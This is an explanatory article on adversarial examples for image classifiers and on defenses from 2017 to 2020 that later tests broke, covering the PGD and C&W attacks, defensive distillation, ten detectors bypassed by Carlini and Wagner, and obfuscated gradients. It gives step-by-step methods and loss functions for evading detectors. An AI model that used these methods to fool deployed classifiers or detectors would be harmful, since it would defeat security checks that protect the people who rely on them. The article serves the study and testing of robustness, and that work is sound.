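# Broken defenses against adversarial examples, 2017 to 2020

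## Adversarial examples and how a defense is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker might take a photograph that a model labels correctly and change its pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice. The model then assigns a wrong label, often with high confidence. Most research on the problem concerns image classifiers, but the same weakness matters for malware detectors, spam filters and other systems that attackers can profit from fooling.

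In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered inputs to evade several widely used kinds of classifier, and proposed that designers use the technique to test their own systems. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that altered inputs could also fool deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition. They also found that an alteration computed for one network could fool another trained on different data.

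A defense is any change to a model, its training or its inputs that is meant to resist such attacks. Researchers published dozens of defenses between 2017 and 2020. Other researchers re-tested many of them and found most to be far weaker than their designers had reported. In early 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect".

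### What counts as a small change

An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if its distance from the original input x is at most ε (epsilon, the perturbation bound) and the model gives it a label other than the correct label y. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that papers proposing attacks therefore tend to report targeted results, while papers proposing defenses tend to report untargeted ones. An attacker who can force any chosen label can also force some wrong label, and a model that resists every wrong label also resists each chosen one.

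Three measures of distance recur in this literature:

- L0 counts how many pixels differ between the two images, however much each one changes.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. It puts no limit on how many values change.

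The most common bound for small color images is an L∞ distance of 8/255, or about 0.031. A digital image normally stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale that range to run from 0 to 1. This bound lets the attacker raise or lower each red, green and blue value in every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 128, for example, may end up anywhere from 120 to 136.

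None of these distances matches human perception exactly, and a real-world attacker has no reason to stay within a limit on them. Carlini and colleagues call such limits highly restrictive as a description of real threats. But they defend using them because a test then has a definite answer, and because a model that fails under a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones.

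Most of the tests use images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 color images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as truck and airplane (Carlini and Wagner, 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*). The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Without an attacker, a standard network classifies over 99% of MNIST images correctly, and a good one classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

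The bounds also differ between datasets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) allowed changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, nearly ten times its limit on CIFAR-10. MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, so a person can still read a digit after fairly large changes. A defense's score is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset, the distance measure and the bound.

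### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier decides whether an MNIST image shows a 7 or a 3 by multiplying each of the 784 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means 7 and a negative total means 3. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05, and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.1.

To lower the score, the attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight and lightens each pixel with a negative one. For simplicity, this example ignores pixels already at the end of their range. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 on average, but all 784 together lower it by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If the original score was +2, which a standard logistic model converts to an 88% probability of a 7, the new score is −1.92 and the probability falls to 13%.

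Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down at random by 0.1, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.14, one twenty-eighth of the worst case. A model can therefore classify noisy images correctly and still fail badly under attack.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that changing each input by ε can move a linear model's score by ε × m × n, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. For a fixed change to each pixel, the total effect therefore grows with the size of the image. The paper's linear model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images altered by up to 0.25 per pixel.

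They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because these networks behave largely linearly, but this is contested. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in its measurements, the original image and its adversarial counterpart did not lie in the same linear region, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Whatever the explanation for deep networks, the sum above is correct for linear models, and the attack that Goodfellow and his co-authors derived from it works on both.

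### How attacks search

A deep network has no single list of weights that shows which direction to change the image, so an attack finds that direction using a loss function, whose value grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss measures how much that value would rise or fall if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.

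The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the input. This is exactly the worst-case change for a linear model, as in the example above, but it is a guess for a deep network, because the gradient gives the slope only at the starting image and the slope may be quite different a short distance away.

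Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the slope after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step takes the image outside the allowed region, the projection Proj brings it back. For an L∞ bound, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The search usually starts from a random point inside the region, and a careful tester restarts it several times because a single run can get stuck.

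Tests by Mądry and colleagues show how much the extra steps matter. Their CIFAR-10 network, hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated along the way), classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At a bound of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On their MNIST network, going from one run of 40 steps to 20 restarts of 100 steps lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

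In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked an undefended ImageNet model using randomly chosen target labels. The one-step method produced the target label for only 2% of images, even when it could try any value of ε, while its iterative version succeeded on 99%. Many defense papers used the one-step method to measure robustness, although its inventors had designed it to be fast and to illustrate a point about linearity, which made it a poor choice for that purpose.

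Carlini and Wagner also introduced the attack that researchers now call C&W. PGD fixes a limit and looks for the greatest damage within it. C&W turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that yields a chosen target label t. In its L2 form it minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, Z stands for the logits, the scores a classifier gives each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The difference inside f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. While this difference is positive, the attack has not succeeded, and the minimization reduces it. With κ set to 0, the reduction stops when the two logits are equal. With a larger κ, it continues until the target's logit is higher by κ, which gives an adversarial example that the model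 misclassifies with high confidence. The constant c is set by binary search, since too small a value never changes the label and too large a value changes the image more than necessary.

The choice of logits over probabilities matters because the softmax is almost flat when a model gives one class a probability near 1. A loss built on probabilities therefore has almost no slope at the original image and a steep slope near the decision boundary. For one such loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a difference of about half a million times, so no single value of c suits both. The logits change at a much steadier rate. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions, and the best produced adversarial examples about three times closer to the original than the worst did.

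### What the attacker knows

A test also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what and how much they may change, and what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and the defense, including the trained weights. If the defense makes random choices when it runs, the attacker knows the probabilities but not which choices it will make. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries to the model or develop the attack on a substitute model.

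A transfer attack creates adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the real target. It exploits a pattern that Szegedy and his co-authors noticed: one adversarial example tends to fool several models. Transfer attacks are normally weaker than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under white-box PGD, but 64.2% against PGD examples made on a separately trained copy and 86.0% when the copy had no adversarial training.

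Most defense papers claim white-box robustness, which means that the model withstands an attacker who knows everything about it. This practice comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm. A model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of how it works. Running a standard PGD program with default settings on a defended model is a white-box attack, since PGD needs the weights, but it is not an adaptive one. The program was tuned on ordinary networks, so if the defense has changed how the loss behaves, the attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

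Anyone who re-tests a defense also has to judge it by what its designers claimed. Carlini and colleagues hold that if the designers claimed robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger L2 change may be worth publishing but does not break the defense.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A model is robust on a given image if no permitted alteration of that image changes the label it assigns. One successful attack disproves robustness, but a failed attack does not prove it, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example that exists. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry between attackers, who need to demonstrate only one successful attack, and defenders, who must show that none exists.

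The main figure in almost every defense paper is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. If the model misclassifies 400 of 1,000 images under attack, the paper reports 60%. The other 600 may include images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack failed to find it, and the test doesn't show which ones these are. A better attack can only add to the 400 failures, so 60% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which could be much lower, even 5%. How close the bound is to the true figure depends on how good the attack was.

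The other route is to prove a lower bound on robustness by showing mathematically that no permitted change can alter the label. In 2019 such proofs mostly worked only for networks designed with the proof in mind. Carlini and colleagues noted that the best unproven defenses often had robustness orders of magnitude higher, though this was an estimate and not a guarantee. Random sampling is no substitute for a proof or an attack, because an attacker searches for failures deliberately. They point out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

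So the evidence for most defenses consisted of failed attacks, usually run by the people who had designed the defense.

### An early warning: defensive distillation

The trouble that this could cause was on display before 2017. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to protect a network by training it twice. Their method depends on a "temperature" T, a number that divides the logits before they enter the softmax. A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes. The procedure runs as follows:

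1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives for every training image. These "soft labels" might put an image at 80% a 7 and 20% a 1, where the ordinary label would just be 7.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Defensive distillation was meant to smooth the model, so that small changes to the input would produce small changes in the output. It reportedly cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and could shrink the gradients that attackers rely on by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

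That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defense with a small fix to the attack its designers had used. Training divides the network's logits by 100, so the network compensates by learning logits about 100 times larger. At test time the division is gone but the logits are still large. Carlini and Wagner measured their total size at 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. With inputs that large, the softmax gives practically 1 to one class and 0 to the rest. Its slope becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the original attack failed because it relied on that slope.

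Defensive distillation did not eliminate adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature T again before computing the gradient and made two minor changes to how the attack picks pixels. The modified attack made the distilled network assign the chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images by changing about 36 pixels in each. Against an unprotected network, it succeeded on 86% of images. They cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it showed no benefit from distillation.

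Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack followed in August. It uses a margin between logits, so the flat softmax does not hinder it. It succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and under all three distance metrics. For randomly chosen targets, distillation raised the average L2 change needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, far short of the near-immunity reported in the original distillation paper.

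High-confidence adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one, so an attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports a similar success using a substitute model. It classes distillation among defenses that only deprive an attacker of useful gradients, a fault known as gradient masking. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up by the method's designers, accepts that attackers can evade the original version and proposes a revised one.

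Dividing the logits by T made other attacks work on distilled networks, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. A tester who used only that method would still have thought the defense worked, even after correcting for the large logits. Carlini and Wagner released the code for their stronger attacks and asked designers to at least try it before trusting a new defense.

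## Ten detection methods bypassed in 2017

Defensive distillation and most other early defenses tried to make a network label altered images correctly. Carlini and Wagner judged in 2017 that none had succeeded. By then, several research groups had turned to building detectors, which recognize adversarial inputs and reject them. This looked easier than labeling those inputs correctly.

For many uses, rejecting an adversarial input is enough. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, suggested that a partly autonomous system could switch off its autonomous mode and ask a person to step in whenever it detected an adversarial input. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, preferred a system that rejects unfamiliar inputs. They argued that training on adversarial examples had not solved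 the problem because an attacker could almost always find new ones for the retrained network.

Detection also had some theoretical support. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, since the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. Given enough examples, a statistical test could then tell the two apart, though they acknowledged that it might need infinitely many. But a classifier also mislabels some ordinary test images, so an error does not prove that an image came from a different distribution.

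Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven papers that proposed detectors and bypassed all ten methods in them. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker ignored the detector.

### Three attackers and two error rates

The study used the C&W attack throughout, in its L2 form and with a chosen target label, and measured the average L2 change that the attack needed. For an undefended MNIST network that average was 2.05. A useful detector should either catch the adversarial examples or force the attacker to make much larger changes. Carlini and Wagner tried three attackers:

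- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks the bare classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its trained weights, and searches for an image that gets past classifier and detector together. This is an adaptive white-box attack.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its designers trained it, but has neither its weights nor its exact training data. This attacker mounts a transfer attack from a copy trained on other data.

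A detector that misses a zero-knowledge attacker's images will also miss those of attackers who know more, so the study often tested such detectors no further. The limited-knowledge test is informative only when a detector stops the zero-knowledge attacker but not the fully informed one.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of natural images it wrongly rejects. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because a detector that rejects everything catches every attack but also rejects every natural image.

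### Detectors built from a second network

The most direct approach is to train a network to tell adversarial images from natural ones. Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself, so an MNIST network had eleven classes instead of ten. They trained an ordinary network, attacked it to produce adversarial examples, labeled these as adversarial, and trained a new network on them together with the original training images.

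In their MNIST tests, the new network detected over 99% of images made with the fast gradient sign method at the larger bounds and 84% of those made with JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a small number of pixels by a large amount. They also tried black-box attacks, which had exposed weaknesses in distillation and other earlier defenses, and the network detected most of those images. But a network trained only on fast gradient sign examples detected fewer than 10% of JSMA examples, so detection depended heavily on which attack was used to make the training data.

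Carlini and Wagner trained their version on C&W examples, and it caught 98.5% of new ones made by an attacker who didn't know about the defense. The perfect-knowledge attacker then ran the C&W attack on the eleven-class network. The attack needs no special design for this, because the "adversarial" class is one more logit that the target's logit has to exceed. It succeeded every time, and the average perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.26.

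Hiding the network's weights from the attacker helped little. When attacker and defender each trained a network on half of the data, 98% of the attacker's examples transferred to the defender's network. The average change was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for networks with no defense. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote to a revised version of their paper that optimization-based attacks defeat their method, though these attacks require more computation.

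Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. This detector was over 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They also tested it with a "second-round" attack, which used gradient sign methods against the detector. The detector still flagged every adversarial image. It also flagged practically every clean image put through this attack, which they did not consider a problem.

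The detector may have learned to recognize the trace of a gradient sign step, which changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, so another such step would only make the trace clearer. Another result in the paper is consistent with this. The detector was trained on CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 0.03 per pixel and caught 99.97% of similar images, but only 0.3% of images altered by up to 0.01. Metzen and colleagues also found that detectors trained on large changes did poorly on small ones.

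### Merging the classifier and the detector

To attack a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner needed a single function that covered both networks. Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for class i, out of n classes, and let D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when the detector judges the image adversarial. They defined a combined classifier G with one class more:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, n

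G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

Suppose the attacker wants the label 3, and the classifier's highest logit is already 10, for the class 3. If the detector's score is 0.4, the extra class gets 1.4 × 10 = 14 and wins, so G labels the image "adversarial". If the score is −0.2, the extra class gets 0.8 × 10 = 8 and loses, so G labels the image a 3. G therefore outputs 3 only when the classifier does so and the detector raises no alarm. (The construction needs the highest logit to be positive, since a negative one would reverse the comparison.)

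The attacker can now run the ordinary C&W attack on G as if it were one undefended network. In the example above, the target already leads the digits and the detector is raising an alarm, so the gap between logits that the attack has to close is

(D(x) + 1) · Z(x)ₜ − Z(x)ₜ = D(x) · Z(x)ₜ

which is 0.4 × 10 = 4. With the target's logit positive, the only way to close the gap is to bring the detector's score down to zero, and the gradient shows which pixels to change. If a later step lets another digit overtake the target, that digit's logit enters the gap and the attack works on it again.

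Many other functions would also combine the two networks. Carlini and Wagner chose this one because it is mostly linear in the networks' scores, so the C&W attack has a workable value for its constant c.

The detector of Gong and colleagues caught 98% of adversarial MNIST images when the attacker was unaware of it, but the attack on G succeeded against it every time. The average change was 2.31, about 13% more than with no detector. Carlini and Wagner also built both detectors for CIFAR-10, where the increase was below 5%. The CIFAR-10 detectors were of little use to begin with, because catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of natural images.

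### A detector on the inner layers

Metzen and colleagues fed their detector the values from an intermediate layer of the classifier instead of the image. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it for CIFAR-10 and confirmed that it caught 99% of images from two simple attacks, the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. The best version they could train caught 81% of C&W examples from an attacker unaware of the detector, and it wrongly rejected 28% of natural images.

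A false positive rate of 28% would make most systems unusable. If 100 out of 10,000 incoming images were adversarial, the detector would catch 81 of them but also reject 2,772 natural ones, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be genuine. The figure may be somewhat unfair to the original, since Carlini and Wagner found the detector very difficult to train and tried several training set-ups. The result of the informed attack is less open to doubt. The attack on G got past both networks with an average change of 0.227, up from 0.169, and the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

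Metzen and colleagues had anticipated this kind of attack and built one themselves. Their "dynamic adversary" followed a weighted mix of two gradients, one to make the classifier err and one to keep the detector from flagging the input. With pixel changes of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and 30% or 40% of the weight on the detector, it reduced detection to near chance and classification accuracy to below 30%. After they retrained the detector against this adversary, detection accuracy stayed above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

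Carlini and Wagner describe attacking only a detector trained on a fixed set of examples, so their result does not cover the retrained version. The evidence for that version comes from its designers' own attack, which they ran at a single, very small perturbation bound.

### Principal components and the blank borders of MNIST

Three of the ten methods used principal component analysis (PCA). This technique expresses an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns called components, and ranks them by how much the training images vary along them. An MNIST image has 784 components. The first few capture broad differences in shape, while the weights on the last ones hardly vary from one digit to the next.

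In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images put unusual weight on the late principal components. Their detector whitens the weights, dividing each by its typical spread in the training data, and then measures how widely the late ones vary. On MNIST it separated clean and adversarial images perfectly. Every image made with the fast gradient sign method lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average clean image.

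Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference on MNIST and looked for its cause. The makers of MNIST placed each digit in the middle of a larger blank frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last components consist mostly of these border pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. An ordinary attack changes pixels everywhere, including the border, where natural MNIST images almost never contain even a faint grey dot. Whitening divides such a dot by a spread close to zero, which probably explains the 10 billion.

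The detector therefore relied on a quirk of how MNIST was assembled, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, and on that dataset Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural images and C&W examples.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported success on CIFAR-10 too, with perfect separation of adversarial and clean images for the fast gradient sign method and a score of 92.8% for an iterative attack. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The size of the changes may account for much of the disagreement. Their fast gradient sign attack moved all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 10/255, which gives an L2 change of about 2.2. The C&W attack needed an L2 change of 0.169 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network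 described above.

They had also attacked their own detector, by adding a penalty that kept the variance of the late weights within one standard deviation of normal. The search found no adversarial examples on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried. Carlini and Wagner did find such examples on MNIST, by letting the attack change only the first components. The late weights then stay the same as in the original image, so a detector that measures only those weights cannot distinguish the two images.

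*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017), a later version of the work in the study, proposed discarding the late components altogether. This defense is a modified classifier, not strictly a detector. It reduces each image to its first K components and classifies those, so the attacker can no longer use the rest. The paper reported that successful attacks needed changes up to five times larger, even when the attacker knew about the defense.

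Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such models on MNIST, with K from 9 to 784. The model with 25 components was nearly three times as hard to attack as the one with all 784, which confirmed the reported gain. But these were fully connected networks, a simple design that ignores which pixels are neighbors, and almost any standard undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to attack. When they put the same reduction in front of a convolutional network, it brought no benefit.

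### A cascade of tests on the hidden layers

Li and Li had seen the same pattern in the late components of a hidden layer and built a detector from it with over 99% accuracy. They abandoned this detector because an attacker who knew about it could remove the pattern, since the late components barely affect the classification. They instead computed summary statistics of each convolutional layer's output, such as extreme values and percentiles, and passed these through a cascade of simple classifiers, one per layer. They argued that an attacker could not use gradients against the cascade because its features were not differentiable.

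The attacker did not need those gradients. The original tests, on ImageNet, had used an older attack, and the first stage alone could clear more than 80% of normal images without error. Carlini and Wagner trained the first stage on C&W examples, and on MNIST it caught 62% of attacks but wrongly rejected 37% of natural images. On CIFAR-10 it caught 56% and wrongly rejected 40%. They did not repeat the test on ImageNet, but noted that other work had found ImageNet classifiers even easier to attack.

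They also reported that the full cascade wrongly rejected 92% of natural MNIST images and 98% of natural CIFAR-10 images, but these figures depend on how the stages combine. In their description, the cascade rejects an image if any stage does, so false alarms accumulate. Li and Li describe the opposite rule, in which each stage immediately accepts any image it classifies as normal and passes only suspicious images to the next. That rule causes fewer false alarms but also catches fewer attacks. The cascade fails under this rule too. Two stages as good as the MNIST one, making independent errors, would wrongly reject 14% of natural images and catch only 38% of attacks.

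### Comparing distributions

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test for whole batches of images, based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of data are. The tester computes this distance between a trusted set and a suspect set, then repeatedly shuffles all the images together, splits them at random into two new sets and computes the distance again. The p-value is the share of random splits at least as far apart as the original sets. A small p-value means the trusted and suspect sets probably came from different distributions.

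The test cannot identify which images in a batch are adversarial. On MNIST, it needed only 50 fast gradient sign images or 100 JSMA images for reliable detection. Carlini and Wagner found that it failed to detect C&W examples, even with 100 MNIST images or all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although the attacker had not tried to evade it. The fast gradient sign images in the original evaluation had changes of 0.275 per pixel, which can add up to an L2 change of 7.7, nearly four times the C&W average on MNIST.

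Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, looked at single images and worked with the network's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. Suppose the network labels an image x as class t. Their kernel density score measures how close x lies to the training images of that class:

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

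The sum runs over the training images s in class t, whose number is |Xₜ|. φ gives the values in the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly the contribution of a training image fades with distance. A training image at the same point as x contributes 1, and a distant one contributes almost nothing, so a low score marks x as suspicious. (The formula as Carlini and Wagner print it lacks the minus sign, without which distant images would raise the score. The version by Feinman and colleagues includes it.)

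On CIFAR-10, the score failed against an attacker who did not know about it. In 80% of cases, the C&W example had a higher density than the image it came from, so by this measure it was more natural than the original. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92% of C&W images, but they had used the L0 form of the attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The average L2 change in their CIFAR-10 images was 2.70.

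On MNIST the detector usually caught examples from an attacker unaware of it, so Carlini and Wagner designed an attack in two stages. They first made an ordinary C&W example. Starting from that image, they continued the search with an extra penalty on low density, which dropped to zero once the image's density score was higher than that of half the training images. The attack worked, but the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice.

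Keeping the training data secret added no further protection. The attack estimated the density from only 100 training images, and it worked equally well when the attacker had 5% of the training data and the defender had the other 95%.

### Random dropout and blurring

The second detector of Feinman and colleagues relied on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in a network. They kept dropout on at test time and ran each image through the network many times. The hope was that a natural image would get nearly the same answer whichever units were missing, while an adversarial one would get varying answers. With L runs, and F_r(x) for the class probabilities in run r, the uncertainty is

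U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σ F_r(x)‖²

U is the variance of the outputs across runs, summed over the classes. If every run gives class A a probability of 1, U is 0. If half the runs give all the probability to A and half to B, the first term is 1, the second is 0.5 and U is 0.5. With the threshold at 0.02, the detector caught 96% of fast gradient sign and JSMA images on MNIST and wrongly rejected under 1% of natural ones. It also did better than most of the other detectors against C&W examples made without knowledge of the defense, catching 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

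Carlini and Wagner attacked it by reusing the combined function G, replacing the detector's score with U(x) minus the threshold. This time the attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A tester who stopped there could have reported that the defense was fairly robust to an adaptive white-box attack.

The problem with the loss was again that no single constant c works for the whole search, because U depends on the softmax probabilities rather than the logits.

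Carlini and Wagner therefore dropped U from the attack and aimed at what makes U small, which is agreement between the runs. They drew a number of fixed networks, each with different units switched off, and added up the ordinary C&W loss for the target label over all of them:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zⱼ(x′)ᵢ − Zⱼ(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Zⱼ denotes the logits of the j-th network. If every network in a large enough sample gives an image the target label, a new random network very probably will too. The uncertainty then stays low, even though the attack never computes it. Each term uses logits, so the gradient stays manageable. This version of the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

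A figure in the original paper had already shown signs of this weakness. Feinman and colleagues had tried an iterative attack that continued well past the point of misclassification, and on CIFAR-10 the attacked image had higher uncertainty than the original in only 4% of cases. So the network was usually more consistent about the wrong label than it had been about the right one. Feinman and colleagues relied on the density score to catch such images and recommended using the two measures together. Carlini and Wagner report attacks on each measure separately but none on the combination.

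Dropout still held up better than any other method in the study. The average change needed for a successful attack rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, close to what people can see. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to dropout's randomness, which forces even a fully informed attacker to find an image that works on many networks at once, a task nearly as hard as making examples that transfer to an unknown model. They called dropout the only defense in the study that they had not completely broken, and randomization the most promising direction for future work.

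The last of the ten methods, from Li and Li, was much simpler. They found that replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it often restored the correct label. This blur also undid 80% of low-confidence C&W examples made without knowledge of it. But a convolutional layer can compute the same average, so the blur amounts to one more layer at the front of the network. Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with that layer included, and the average change needed to fool it did not increase.

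### Five recommendations

Carlini and Wagner closed with advice for anyone proposing a defense, and remarked that most of the papers they had examined followed none of it. That is harsh on some of them. Feinman and colleagues had published their code and tested on three datasets, and both Metzen and colleagues and Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to evade their own detectors. The recommendations were:

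1. Test with the strongest known attacks. The fast gradient sign method and JSMA are reasonable first checks, but most detectors that caught them failed against stronger attacks.
2. Show that an attacker who knows the defense cannot evade it. The tester should build a differentiable function that is lowest when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector, and then run a strong iterative attack on it. Detectors broken in 2020 show that the choice of this function remained a difficulty.
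3. Report true and false positive rates, including at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. On an even mix of images, 60% accuracy could mean catching a fifth of attacks with no false alarms, or catching all of them while rejecting 80% of natural images.
4. Test on more than MNIST. The kernel density detector was among the most effective on MNIST and useless on CIFAR-10.
5. Release the source code. For seven of the ten defenses Carlini and Wagner could not obtain any, even after writing to the designers, and had to rebuild the defense themselves.

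## How the ICLR 2018 defenses hid their gradients

By the time the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, chose its papers for 2018, it was standard practice to test a defense with an iterative attack such as PGD or C&W. Several of the accepted defenses appeared to withstand these attacks even in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows everything about the model. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine that claimed white-box robustness but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on the attacks having no useful gradient to follow.

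If a defense makes the gradient that PGD follows zero, random or extremely large, PGD won't find adversarial examples however many steps it takes, even though some may lie well within the bound.

### Masking that comes from the design

A network can learn to mask its gradients during training. For example, a network trained on adversarial examples from a weak attack can learn weights that make its gradients point in the wrong direction. The weak attack then fails, although the network is hardly more robust than before.

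Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for a special case, gradient masking that a defense's design necessarily causes. For example, a step that rounds pixel values before classification has a slope of zero whatever weights the network learns. Some designers broke gradient descent on purpose and others did so as a side effect of a step they had added for another reason, but the term covers both.

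Defensive distillation sits between the two. Training produced the oversized logits that flattened its softmax, but the temperature procedure made that outcome almost inevitable.

How an attacker gets past a defense depends on what hides the gradient. When a known component blocks it, the attacker can find that component in the description of the defense and work around it. Learned masking is spread through the weights, so the attacker has no single part to replace and needs another method, such as a transfer attack or one that uses no gradients.

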